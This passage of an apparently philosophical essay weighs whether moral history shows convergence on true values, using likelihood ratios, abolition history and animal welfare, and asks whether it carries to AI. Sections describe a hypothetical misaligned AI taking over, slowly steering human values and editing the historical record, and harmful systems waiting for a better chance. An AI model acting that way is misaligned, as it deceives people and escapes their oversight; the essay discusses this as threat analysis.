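Suppose five value systems compete and one of them, C, comes to dominate the world. On the first hypothesis, the winner was chosen at random. On the second, the morally correct system had an 80% chance of winning and each of the others had a 5% chance. Either way, everyone in the resulting society learns to judge by C's values.

| Description of the result | Probability if the winner was chosen by lot | Probability if history tracks truth | Likelihood ratio |
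|---|---|---|---|
| The winning system is good by the winners' own standard | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C won, and C is the system that a reliable judge had named as correct beforehand | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |

Someone who gave truth-tracking a 20% chance of being right should still do so after learning that the winners approve of themselves. If she instead learns that C met a correct standard fixed in advance, her odds rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, which is a probability of 50%.

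A natural reply is that the evidence is more specific than the first row suggests. Liberalism in particular won, not just whatever values the winners held, and the person making the argument is confident that liberalism is correct. It seems, then, that she should be able to use the second row.

The answer depends on where her confidence comes from. Let *c* be the probability she would give to C's being the correct system if she did not know which system had won. If history tracks truth, the probability that C wins is

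0.8 × *c* + 0.05 × (1 − *c*)

| Probability that C is correct, before learning who won | Probability that C wins if history tracks truth | Likelihood ratio against a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 0.425 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.725 | 3.6 |
| 100% | 0.800 | 4.0 |

If her confidence in liberalism comes entirely from growing up in a liberal society, she has no reason independent of the outcome to prefer it to the other four systems, so she should use 20%, which makes the ratio 1. If she has reasons that would have persuaded her in any of the five worlds, such as an argument about suffering, she can use a higher figure. Most people would find it very hard to tell how far their own reasons would pass this test, because their upbringing also partly determines which arguments convince them.

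A standard written down early is useful because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the result, but the table shows that there must also be some reason to trust it. A prophecy from 1700 that picked one of the five systems at random would leave the ratio at 1 even if it turned out to be right.

### The archive of a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those its developers intended. Suppose such a system has the final goal of making paperclips, as in Bostrom's example, and takes over the world. It keeps a complete archive of human history and assesses that history by its own goal.

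By the standard of paperclip production, people did nothing of value for most of history. Then they learned to work metal, draw wire and build factories. In the late nineteenth century they began to manufacture paperclips, and output grew. Finally the AI turned the whole economy over to the task. The archive would contain a long trend toward the winner's values, which sped up at the end and eventually reached every country. The changes would also fit together, since each helped to increase the supply of paperclips. The AI could then argue that the best explanation for the trend is that intelligent minds became better at recognising what matters.

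No human reader would accept a victorious AI system's approval of its own victory as evidence that paperclips matter. Human approval of the liberal trend is no better as evidence that the trend is progress. The likelihood ratio is 1 in both cases, because the survivors would approve whether or not their values were right.

Human values may still be better than the machine's. People may have excellent reasons to think that suffering matters and paperclips don't, but the fact that the people left to judge care about suffering is not one of them.

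The two histories would also differ in ways a neutral reader could check. In the AI's archive, the decisive change would come suddenly, when the system became powerful enough to impose it. The humans who lost would never have been persuaded, so the change would fail the test that the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed for changes of outlook. Slavery ended partly by force too, but over generations many people in slaveholding societies also came to think it was wrong. That difference is evidence whether or not the reader likes the outcome.

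A slower takeover would be harder to recognise. If an AI system influenced schools, news and private conversation for a century, it could move human values toward its own goals so gradually that each generation accepted the next step willingly. The historical record would then show peaceful change and sincere conversion. If the system controlled that record, it could also edit it. Gradual change is therefore reassuring only to the extent that people know what persuaded them and can trust the record of it.

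### What the absence of a takeover shows

Humans can review their history only if no AI has wiped them out or taken control of what they know. Any human historian able to ask whether a machine has ever taken over the world would therefore find that none has. This seems to make the absence of a takeover useless as evidence about AI values.

There is a similar debate about natural disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that the geological record leads people to underestimate the risk of events that could have killed everyone, because nobody would be left to observe a history with a fatal one. They called these unobservable histories the anthropic shadow.

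Thomas thinks this is a mistake, and that survival is evidence of low risk. He compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds on the diet learns almost nothing from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. He would learn a lot if he picked ten young people at random and all of them lived to 100. Thomas also imagines an observer on Mars, whose existence never depended on whether volcanoes destroyed life on Earth. She would take Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. He argues that people on Earth should conclude the same.

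Thomas's argument seems right for volcanoes, which have had billions of years to end life on Earth. AI systems that could conceivably take over the world have existed for a few years at most, if at all. Suppose the chance of a takeover each year would be 5% if such systems had harmful goals and zero if they had good values.

| Years in which a takeover was possible | Chance of no takeover if AI goals are harmful | Ratio in favour of good values, counting survival as evidence | Ratio if survival doesn't count |
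|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 3 | 86% | 1.2 | 1 |
| 50 | 8% | 13 | 1 |

The centuries before capable AI count as zero years of evidence. The absence of a takeover is therefore weak evidence about AI values at present, mainly because AI systems have lacked the opportunity. The observer condition is secondary, so this holds whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow. That dispute would matter a great deal after fifty years of very capable systems. Even then, the 13 would be too high if good security had kept harmful systems in check, or if some of them were waiting for a better chance.

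### Would the same reasoning discredit science?

Modern people also judge old scientific theories by modern ones, so science is bound to appear to have moved toward the truth. Huemer compares moral progress with scientific progress, so he could object that reasoning that undermines astronomy as well as ethics must contain a mistake.

But the main evidence for scientific theories comes from observations that could have contradicted them, not from scientists' approval of them. In 1919, Eddington helped to organise expeditions to photograph stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. Einstein's new theory of gravity implied that the Sun would shift the apparent position of a star at its edge by about 1.75 arcseconds, roughly twice the figure calculated from Newton's theory. Einstein had published his figure before anyone took the photographs, which could have shown it to be wrong. The first measurements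 were rough, but much more precise ones later agreed with his prediction. Even a committed follower of Newton could have checked the result by measuring the same photographs.

Working technology provides another check. A person who rejects everything doctors believe about measles can still count how many vaccinated and unvaccinated children catch it.

Caring about prediction is, to some extent, itself a standard that won. But astronomers in ancient Babylon and followers of Ptolemy also wanted to know when the next eclipse would come, so the theories that lost did worse on a test that their own supporters accepted.

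Agreement among scientists is weaker evidence on its own. In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén argues that the chance that some theory nobody has thought of fits the evidence as well as the accepted one depends heavily on social and historical facts, such as how scientific communities are organised and how much time has passed. If many well-placed people have spent a century looking for a rival and failed, there probably isn't a good one, but the lack of rivals means very little if nobody was free to look. The same should hold for moral views, so the taboo on defending some defeated values makes agreement about them weaker evidence.

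Morality has some of the checks that science has, because many moral beliefs rest on factual ones. In the 1870s, some doctors opposed higher education for women because they thought study would damage women's health. Women went to university and their health did not suffer, which anyone could see whatever they thought about equality. To the extent that moral change came from correcting errors like this one, it was learning, and the selection effect doesn't undermine it. But no such test can show that a woman's interests count as much as a man's. Huemer needs evidence for claims of this kind, and he has none comparable to the eclipse photographs.

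### The contingentist challenge

Leffler (2024), in *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, uses this difference between factual and moral beliefs to argue against moral realism. He targets non-naturalism like Huemer's, which holds that people intuit moral facts that don't cause anything.

The argument extends a well-known one that the philosopher Sharon Street made in 2006. She claimed that evolution had strongly shaped people's moral attitudes by favouring whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. If that process had no connection with moral truth, it almost certainly led people away from the truth. If there was a connection, evolution must have selected for an ability to detect moral truth, which is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one based on reproduction.

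Leffler thinks evolution is the wrong place to look for the cause of recent change. Moral attitudes have shifted a great deal in fifty years, which is far too fast for natural selection. He looks instead at what he calls contingent influences, which can change people's moral attitudes without reliably leading them to moral truth. These include copying one's own group, prejudice, emotion, and making public moral statements that are not quite sincere. Reasoning can also be contingent in this sense, because people often reason from whatever values they already have. The argument then goes as follows:

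1. Contingent influences have shaped people's moral attitudes to a significant extent.
2. Either these influences are connected with the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in, or they are not.
3. If they are not, they have very probably led people away from those facts.
4. If they are, they tend to give people moral knowledge, but no good explanation of moral progress is likely to work that way.
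5. So people don't know the moral facts that non-naturalists believe in.
6. If people don't know these facts, non-naturalism is false.

Contingent influences affect factual beliefs too, but people can check those beliefs. In Leffler's example, someone who has learned to believe that the howling of the wind at midnight is a ghost can go outside and look. If a moral fact has no effects, people have nothing comparable to look at.

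The third step isn't enough to refute Huemer. His account needs only a weak capacity for insight among many stronger influences, so showing that those influences are strong doesn't show that the insight is missing.

The fourth step is more damaging. Leffler points out that grasping a moral truth may seem exactly like accepting a falsehood, both to the moral expert and to anyone watching. Huemer's account therefore gives no way to predict when or where a discovery will occur. This resembles the selection effect on a smaller scale. People today credit Locke with insight into religious toleration partly because his side won. Many educated people a century ago would have credited the eugenicists with insight, and almost nobody does now. Without some test other than later opinion, it is hard to tell whether the reformers who won also had better moral judgement.

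Some realists answer Street by looking for a third factor that connects evolution with moral truth. David Enoch suggests that survival is good, so beliefs that evolved because they promote survival are likely to be roughly correct. Leffler replies that no such factor could connect truth with culture, because almost any moral view can become fashionable. Leffler's claim seems exaggerated for basic rules, since a society that let its members kill each other freely would not last long. The claim is much more plausible for the questions on Huemer's list, such as slavery, because some societies lasted for centuries with slavery and others have lasted without it.

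Leffler assumes that some moral progress has happened. He uses this to reject views on which there is no moral knowledge, and to favour views that connect moral truth more closely with human attitudes or ordinary facts, such as Railton's naturalism. Someone worried about the selection effect should not grant the assumption so easily. The claim that values improved needs support other than the approval of those who inherited them, and naturalists need that support as much as Huemer does.

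Leffler acknowledges that the last step is also open to dispute, because there could be moral facts that nobody knows. This would save a kind of realism, but it would not help the argument about AI, because minds can't converge on truths that none of them can find. If AI systems could find moral truths in some way that humans can't, human history would contain no evidence of it.

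## Features of the record that could tell the hypotheses apart

Several features of history might help distinguish the hypotheses, though approval of the outcome can't. They include whether societies changed without influencing one another, whether reforms succeeded against the interests of powerful people, whether concern has reached beings who can't demand it, whether the losing side lost an argument, and whether anyone foresaw the result. A committed slaveholder could accept the findings on all of these without sharing any modern values.

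Evidence about humans can't separate the two convergence hypotheses, so "convergence" in this section means either of them.

### How many separate cases there are

Slavery is now illegal in about 190 countries, but many of them copied the law, inherited it from a colonial power or adopted it under pressure. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a common cause inside every society than it would be if each country had decided alone. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who asked in 1888 whether societies with similar customs had developed them separately or taken them from a single source.

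Statisticians can estimate how much such connections matter. Faes, Molenberghs and colleagues (2009), in *The Effective Sample Size and an Alternative Small-Sample Degrees-of-Freedom Method*, define the effective sample size as the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the connected ones. Suppose there are *n* countries, each with variance σ², and the correlation between any two is *r*. The variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. The average of *m* independent countries would have a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal gives

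*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between any two countries | What 190 countries are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

If the correlation *r* between countries is 0.5, 190 countries count as about two independent ones. Adding more countries would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ *r*, which is 2 here.

Nobody has measured *r* for the abolition of slavery, and the formula assumes that every pair of countries is equally connected. If influence fades with distance, the loss of independent observations is much smaller. Faes and colleagues also consider observations in a sequence, where the correlation is *r* between neighbours, *r*² between observations two places apart, and so on. In that case, 190 countries with *r* = 0.5 would count as 64 independent observations. The real pattern is probably between these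 two, since countries influence their neighbours most but Britain pressured states across the world.

There is good evidence that the connections are strong. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023) studied measures of economic development and cultural values, including the two dimensions of the World Values Survey. Geographical closeness and shared cultural ancestry often explained more than half of the variation between countries. That share is not the *r* in the formula, but it makes a very low *r* hard to believe. They also simulated pairs of national traits with no causal link between them. When both traits were strongly clustered in space, an ordinary analysis found a link up to 77% of the time, instead of the 5% expected by chance.

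This problem also affects the hypotheses that rival convergence. Rich countries are often close together and share a history, so the correlation between wealth and liberal values rests on far fewer independent cases than there are countries. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published correlations across countries, half were compatible with no relationship.

*Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) warns researchers not to correct for such connections by default, because a correction can add bias as well as remove it, depending on what causes what. If Brazilians read British arguments against slavery and found them convincing, the two countries agree partly because people reflected, and discounting Brazil would throw away evidence for convergence. If Brazil instead gave in to British warships, its agreement adds no such evidence. The correlation could be the same in either case,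 so historians have to find out how Britain influenced Brazil.

### Changes without contact

Societies that had no contact avoid the problem. The convergence hypotheses predict that they will tend to change in the same direction, though perhaps at very different times. The selection and victory hypothesis predicts that changes will follow conquest, trade and imitation. The prosperity and self-interest hypothesis predicts that an isolated society will change when it grows richer or when its majority gains power.

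The widest agreement without recent contact is among the nomadic foragers who, as Cofnas describes, reject hierarchy. They live as far apart as the Amazon and the Australian outback, so they can't all have copied a single recent source. But self-interest predicts that they would all object to being ruled by a bully.

The idea that people should care about those outside their own group also arose more than once. In the fifth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued that people should care as much for other families and states as for their own. Greek and Roman Stoics later taught that all humans belong to one community, and there is no sign that they had heard of him. This is some evidence that reflection leads humans toward impartial views, but both China and Rome kept slaves for many centuries afterwards.

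Lasting reforms without outside influence are harder to find. The Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the trade in slaves in AD 9 and withdrew the ban three years later. Korea is a better case. In 1801, when it had very little contact with Europe, its government freed about 66,000 state-owned slaves. According to the decree, a king should regard all his subjects equally as his children. But the state also stood to gain, because slaves had been running away in large numbers, and free commoners paid taxes and owed military service. Private slavery continued for most of the century.

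People reached the idea of equal concern independently in several places, but few isolated societies ended slavery. This favours selection and victory as an explanation of how abolition became universal, but it doesn't show why abolition began.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

The convergence hypothesis predicts that some reforms will succeed even though powerful people lose by them, because enough people act on good reasons. The self-interest hypothesis predicts that the powerful will accept reform only when they lose little by it or the oppressed can force them. The selection hypothesis explains little about why a reform begins, but it predicts that the reform will spread if its supporters are strong, and that values that place heavy burdens on a society will tend to weaken it.

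British abolition is the most important case for this test. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, describes what Britain gave up. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic. British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, almost all of it with slave labour. Both shares were rising, yet Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

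In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery in the British sugar islands was already in decline and that ending it served British capitalism. In *Econocide* (1977), Seymour Drescher argued instead that Britain had destroyed a profitable system while it was still growing. Kaufmann and Pape draw on his figures and regard the theory of decline as discredited. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21% in 1803–1807, just as Parliament abolished the slave trade.

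In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown explains why an antislavery movement formed in the 1780s and not earlier. Many people already thought slavery was wrong, but they rarely acted on it. During the American Revolution, British writers blamed American planters for slavery and Americans blamed British merchants, which turned a shared embarrassment into a political issue. Brown thinks the Revolution made the movement possible but did not cause it. The American Quaker Anthony Benezet is the only abolitionist he can name who cared about nothing else as much as antislavery. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's chief organiser in England, wanted to make a name for himself. Nearly all the abolitionists still believed that Africans were inferior, and they did not ask enslaved people what they wanted.

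Kaufmann and Pape also find mixed motives. Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England, formed the core of the antislavery movement. Many of them saw slavery as part of the corruption of England's aristocracy and established Church, and feared that God would punish the nation for it. *The Moral Geography of British Anti-Slavery Responsibilities* (2012) similarly argues that a sense of national complicity was crucial in moving individual Britons to act. These people acted from conviction, but they were concerned as much with England's moral state as with the equality of all humans.

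They also needed luck. The three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5% of English adults in 1807 and 6% in the mid-1830s. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the ruling elite accepted abolition in 1807 partly to repair its reputation. In 1832 Dissenters and their allies gave the Whig party its winning margin and could demand emancipation in return. Tens of thousands of slaves had also revolted in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the fear of more revolts made slavery look harder to sustain.

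The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 began freeing more than 800,000 people. Parliament paid their owners £20 million, about 5% of a year's national output according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), and gave the slaves nothing. Compensation therefore greatly reduced the slaveholders' losses and shifted much of the cost to taxpayers.

### What the campaign cost and how it spread

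Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the effort against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. Most of the British figure is lost business, not government spending, so it depends on assumptions about what British traders would have earned if slavery had continued. But even a much lower estimate would make this an unusually expensive moral policy.

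Some supporters of abolition expected it to cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. From 1835 to 1846, British consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar because import duties favoured sugar grown by free workers. Parliament then began to equalise the duties, which let in cheaper sugar grown by slaves. Moral conviction evidently led people to accept large costs, but only up to a point.

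The Royal Navy tried to stop other countries' slave ships. At the peak of this effort, around 1850, it used more than 14% of its fleet, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. That was a modest share of the trade, since slavers carried an average of about 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade between 1811 and 1850. Gwee and Tan also studied Parliament's votes on withdrawing the patrols and concluded that members supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons.

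The March 1850 vote is weaker evidence of ideology than it seems. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained at the time that the prime minister, Lord John Russell, had forced members to treat the motion as a vote of confidence in his government. Some members may therefore have voted to keep the patrols because they wanted Russell to stay in office.

Britain also bribed, threatened and fought other states to make them stop trading slaves. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and Brazil passed an effective ban in 1850 after a short conflict with Britain. Cuba enforced its own ban in 1867, again under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, and independent French and American decisions with the rest.

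Some historians give more weight to persuasion and law. Martinez, in *Slave Trade on Trial*, argues that people and nations deliberately ended the trade because they had come to see it as a violation of human rights, and that treaties and courts were essential. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes a growing international consensus against slavery from the mid-1840s, along with treaties that allowed states to enforce it by military means. But a government could sign a treaty without sharing the moral conviction behind it. William Hutt, a member of Parliament who wanted to end the patrols, complained in a speech recorded in Hansard that hardly any government except the American one honestly cooperated. He may have exaggerated to support his case, but the slavers' continued success suggests that he was at least partly right.

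Brown goes further and says that no country abolished slavery independently of the British Empire's example or force. Haiti is a clear exception, because its slaves began to free themselves by revolt in 1791. Brown also groups example with force, but an example can persuade people in a way that force does not. Still, he is right that a general economic process did not make abolition inevitable. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

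These events support two different readings. On a hopeful reading, people recognised a wrong that enriched their country, organised against it and paid for decades to end it. On a less hopeful one, a religious minority found a political opening in one country, which happened to have the world's strongest navy. If the same opening had occurred in a weaker country, slavery might still be legal in much of the world.

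Both readings seem largely correct because they concern different stages. Self-interest doesn't easily explain how the campaign began, since most abolitionists were neither slaves nor competitors of the planters. Power explains much of how abolition then spread worldwide. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% in 1850, so abolition didn't spread because it made sugar producers richer. Britain could afford the loss because it was strong for other reasons.

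The cost of British abolition shows that many abolitionists were sincere, but people also make great sacrifices for bad causes. Hundreds of thousands of Confederate soldiers died in a war to preserve slavery. The British case is perhaps twice as likely if moral reasons can move people to act against their interests as it would be if self-interest were the main cause of moral change. It is much weaker evidence about whether those reasons track a moral truth.

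### Animals, who cannot protest

Slaves could revolt, and women could organise and strike. Animals can't do any of these, so their treatment tests whether moral concern grows without pressure from those it benefits.

If reflection draws people toward good values, and suffering matters whoever suffers, concern for animals should grow and eventually change how people treat them. This might happen late, because such concern is far from existing norms. If self-interest drives moral change, people should protect animals where doing so requires little sacrifice. Prosperity could both help and harm animals, since safer people may feel more empathy while richer people buy more meat. On the selection hypothesis, protections should spread only if they don't put a society at a disadvantage, for instance by making its food expensive.

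Laws and attitudes have moved toward concern for animals. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Two years later William Wilberforce, who had led the fight against the slave trade in Parliament, helped found the society that became the RSPCA. The European Union has banned the barest cages for laying hens since 2012. In 2018, about 63% of California voters supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very tight confinement.

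By contrast, the treatment of most animals has worsened. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. By 2025, according to Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill, people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year in factory farms, or over eight for every person alive. They put the number of chickens killed at about 200 million a day. The US federal law on humane slaughter does not cover chickens. In a 2023 Gallup poll, only 4% of Americans said they were vegetarian and 1% vegan.

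Animal protections are strongest where people give up the least for them. Few people lose anything when a government bans dog fighting, but a ban on intensive chicken farming would raise the price of a common food. Self-interest with a little empathy would produce this pattern. It is a problem for the convergence hypothesis because people have had the argument against making animals suffer for well over two centuries and have enormously increased the practice it condemns.

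Huemer could reply that his liberalism concerns persons, so it doesn't cover animals. That would protect his claim about the trend but make the trend less encouraging. A mind far more powerful than the beings around it needs a reason to care about those who can't resist, and liberal concern limited to persons who can press their claims doesn't provide one.

A better reply is that it is too early to judge the outcome. Brown says the movement against the slave trade began when the trade was at its height, so a growing industry doesn't show that reform will fail. He also compares slavery with eating meat and thinks later generations may find today's habits just as shocking. But he adds that people already know eating meat is cruel and do it anyway. If he is right, people often fail to act on moral knowledge, which weakens any argument that assumes such knowledge leads to good conduct.

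Future events could make this test much stronger. If governments ban factory farms after meat grown from cells becomes cheaper than chicken, the bans would show little about moral insight, because they would fit the theory that abolition succeeded once wage labour offered a workable alternative. If large countries ban factory farming while it is still the cheapest way to produce meat, the convergence hypothesis will have passed a hard test. At present the evidence favours self-interest over convergence by perhaps two to one.

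### Whether the winners won an argument

In *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000), Bernard Williams asked when a change of outlook counts as an improvement that both sides could recognise. Supporters of an old scientific theory can often see, by standards they already accept, that a new one explains something theirs could not. Williams doubted that liberalism had defeated the old European order in this way. Liberals would have won an argument only if the defenders of kings and nobles had shared some aim with them, such as freedom or reason, and had seen that liberal ideas served it better. He saw little sign of such agreement until late in the process.

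The convergence hypothesis predicts many changes that pass Williams's test. If selection and victory explain moral change, the losers should change their minds mainly after they lose. If prosperity and self-interest explain it, opinions should shift as circumstances change, and arguments should follow the shift more than they cause it.

The case of judicial torture passes this test fairly well. In 1764 the Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued that torture acquits criminals who are strong enough to endure pain and convicts innocent people who are too weak to endure it. Judges who used torture wanted to find the guilty, so they could recognize this as a serious objection without accepting any new moral principle.

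Slavery gives mixed evidence. One old defence of it was that slaves had been captured in a just war and spared death. Asterisk's interview with Brown describes how people came to see this as a convenient fiction in the mid-eighteenth century. Even a slaveholder who relied on this defence could see that traders were not buying only prisoners of just wars. But discrediting it did not end slavery. Hopster takes the long delay between the first moral objections and abolition as evidence that new moral insight alone did not set off the change. In the American South, defenders of slavery grew bolder as criticism increased. By 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun was calling it a positive good, and it took a war to free most American slaves. Many white Southerners then built a system of segregation, which suggests that they had not accepted the moral case against slavery.

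Williams's test is harder to apply when new groups enter the debate, a factor Hopster emphasises. Once women can vote, politicians who oppose women's rights may lose elections because women have convinced men or because women voted against them. The public debate could look much the same in both cases.

On balance, persuasion played a larger part than we would expect from selection alone. But the losers who recognised a better argument usually shared a religion, a legal tradition and a human capacity for sympathy with the winners. Their agreement is evidence for convergence among people who already have much in common.

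### Whether anyone saw the changes coming

If careful reasoning finds good values, people who reasoned carefully long ago should have reached later moral views before most others did. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the Cold Takes blog, proposes in *Future-proof ethics* (2022) looking for an approach to ethics that will still look good after further moral progress. His candidate applies a few principles consistently, gives great weight to the total benefit to everyone affected, and counts every being that can suffer or enjoy its life.

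The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham started from similar principles, so he is a natural test case. In a 1789 book, he wrote that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. He opposed slavery and thought the case for giving women the vote was sound in principle. Around 1785 he wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a capital crime in England.

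The essay is Bentham's most impressive success. Almost everyone around him rejected its conclusion, but many societies later reached it without his help. He was afraid to publish the essay, and it first appeared in full in 1978, eleven years after England had begun to decriminalise such acts. His other views could have been adopted partly because his followers worked for them, but this essay can have had very little influence on the reform it anticipated.

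However, lists of Bentham's successes tend to leave out the rest of his record. He spent years promoting the Panopticon, a prison where inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them. He defended torture in limited circumstances. He called natural rights nonsense, but later reformers won many of their victories by appealing to human rights. In the passage on animals, he accepted killing them for food, so he didn't clearly anticipate any future ban on meat.

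Other reformers' failures are even easier to forget. Many campaigners against slavery also wanted to stop people drinking alcohol, and they could have described this as the next step in moral progress. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920 but repealed the ban in 1933.

One writer who correctly predicted moral change is weak evidence of insight if we chose that writer after seeing the result. Suppose 100 writers each toss a coin to guess which way opinion will move on ten moral issues. Each has an 11 in 1,024 chance of getting at least nine right, so we should expect about one of them to do so. Quoting only that writer could make luck look like insight. A fair test would choose writers by their method of reasoning before seeing how their views fared, record all their moral proposals and count the failures too.

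The choice of issues also matters. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the usual story of expanding moral concern leaves out what people have stopped caring about. Most modern societies give very little moral weight to gods, ancestors, graves and sacred places, which mattered greatly to ancient ones. His other examples include fetuses and prisoners. Modern people count each expansion as progress and define whatever they have excluded as never having deserved concern.

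Gods are the least convincing example on Gwern's list, because someone who stops making sacrifices when she no longer believes in Zeus has changed her mind about a fact. Ancestors are harder to dismiss, since everyone agrees that they lived and had wishes about what would happen after their deaths. The list shows that a writer in 1700 who predicted that concern would widen in every direction would have been wrong about a good deal. It doesn't show that concern has shrunk overall, because there is no neutral way to weigh a billion chickens against a family's dead ancestors.

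Bentham's record is still better than most people's, and the unpublished essay is hard to explain as imitation or self-interest. This is weak evidence for convergence, and it would be much stronger if it came from a full count of successes and failures.

### The direction and strength of the tests

The likelihood ratios below are rough judgements. British abolition bears on three of the tests, so multiplying the ratios would count some of the evidence twice.

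| Test | Convergence compared with selection and victory | Convergence compared with prosperity and self-interest |
|---|---|---|
| Independent cases | About 2 to 1 against convergence, because most abolition followed contact or pressure | About even, because foragers and Korea fit both |
| Change against powerful interests | About even, because conviction began the British campaign and power spread it | About 2 to 1 for convergence |
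| Concern for those who can't press their claims | About 1.5 to 1 against convergence | About 2 to 1 against convergence |
| Persuasion and prediction | About 1.5 to 1 for convergence | Slightly for convergence, perhaps 1.2 to 1 |

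## What carries over from human societies to artificial minds

Even if the evidence for convergence were much stronger than it is, and human societies had moved toward good values because people reflected, showing that AI systems will do the same would take a further argument. That argument can't come from history, because every society in the record is human.

The two convergence hypotheses both predict that reflection will draw humans toward good values, and they disagree only about other minds. Abolition, votes for women and any other reform historians might discover are therefore each as probable on one hypothesis as on the other, so human moral history can't show which is right. Similarly, a drug trial that enrols only adults can't show whether the drug would work in children, however many adults it enrols and however well the drug works in them.

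History can raise the probability of both hypotheses by counting against their rivals, so convergence for all minds may become more probable. But the odds between the two hypotheses stay the same.

Differences between individual people provide a little evidence that the history of societies can't. If reflection led any capable mind to care about others, it should do so in intelligent people who lack normal sympathy. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real amoralists, who understand morality well in theory but feel no motivation to follow it. Railton is more hopeful. According to Dung, Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to moral considerations and to other features of the world by connected means, so a very intelligent machine might acquire both abilities together. The evidence is thin either way, and psychopaths are far more like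 other humans than any machine is.

### How plausible universal convergence is beforehand

Without evidence from history, the choice between the two hypotheses depends mostly on how plausible each seemed to begin with. One defender of convergence, writing on an online forum, gives about a 75% chance that a fair share of possible minds, including humans, would reach roughly the same values after full reflection. The same writer put it at 60% two years earlier and does not consider the figure robust.

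| Where human reflection leads | Probability |
|---|---|
| Each person ends up with significantly different values, and the agreement seen so far is temporary | 40% |
| Many humans converge, but on values that depend on human peculiarities | 15% |
| Humans converge on something more universal, which some alien minds would also reach | 45% |

Convergence among humans only comes last because it needs the most complicated story. In the other two outcomes, one rule covers all minds: either reflection brings them together or it doesn't. The middle outcome adds that human minds are close enough to each other for reflection to unite them, and too far from other minds for it to go further. (The writer also allows that very different minds might reach a common aim by bargaining, which may be part of the reason why 75% is higher than 45%.)

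This appeal to simplicity is weaker than it looks. Nearly all humans enjoy sugar, but nobody concludes that most intelligent minds would too because "humans only" is a more complicated rule. The taste has a known cause in human ancestry, and human moral agreement may have one as well, in which case limiting it to humans adds no complexity. The writer's intuitions also support this to some extent, since they are stronger for people from similar cultures than for people from distant ones. If agreement weakens with cultural distance among humans, it could disappear between humans and machines.

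The 75% claim could also be true without making AI safe, because it concerns a share of *possible* minds, and the systems developers build may fall outside that share. The writer suspects that the universal group might consist mostly of minds whose moral intuitions evolved in social settings. AI systems did not evolve that way, although they learn from the writings of humans, who did.

Some of the agreement might also be about means rather than ends. A society that valued only paperclips and another that valued only staples would probably both ban theft, because each would need order to produce what it values.

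### Conditions that held for humans

If reflection changed human values, it did so under particular conditions. Many Britons thought slavery was wrong long before they acted against it, so the opportunity to reflect was evidently not enough. Other features of human life may have made people listen to moral arguments and act on them.

Nearly everyone shares a set of emotions without which Singer's argument from consistency would have no concern to extend. AI systems never had to raise children or win friends. Language models learn a great deal about human feelings by predicting enormous amounts of text, but a system can know how grief affects people without caring that it does. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared how models and people rate the meanings of words. Larger models were closer to people on most aspects of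 meaning, but not on emotion or animacy (whether something is alive), the two features to which human sympathy largely responds. The study did not test values.

People are also roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. This is why a dozen foragers could restrain a bully, and why Gauthier expects competitors to agree on fair terms. An AI system that could make thousands of copies of itself and think much faster than any person might not need anyone's agreement. Several such systems might have to treat each other fairly, but they need not treat humans fairly, just as the citizens of ancient Athens practised equality among themselves while keeping slaves.

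The powerful have also usually needed other people's work, which gives workers bargaining power when they strike. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if liberal values spread because they suited post-industrial economies, there is no reason to expect the trend to continue once AI can do nearly all work, because human labour would then have no economic value. Rulers who live on oil revenue already depend less on their subjects, and some political scientists think this helps explain why several oil-rich states have remained autocracies.

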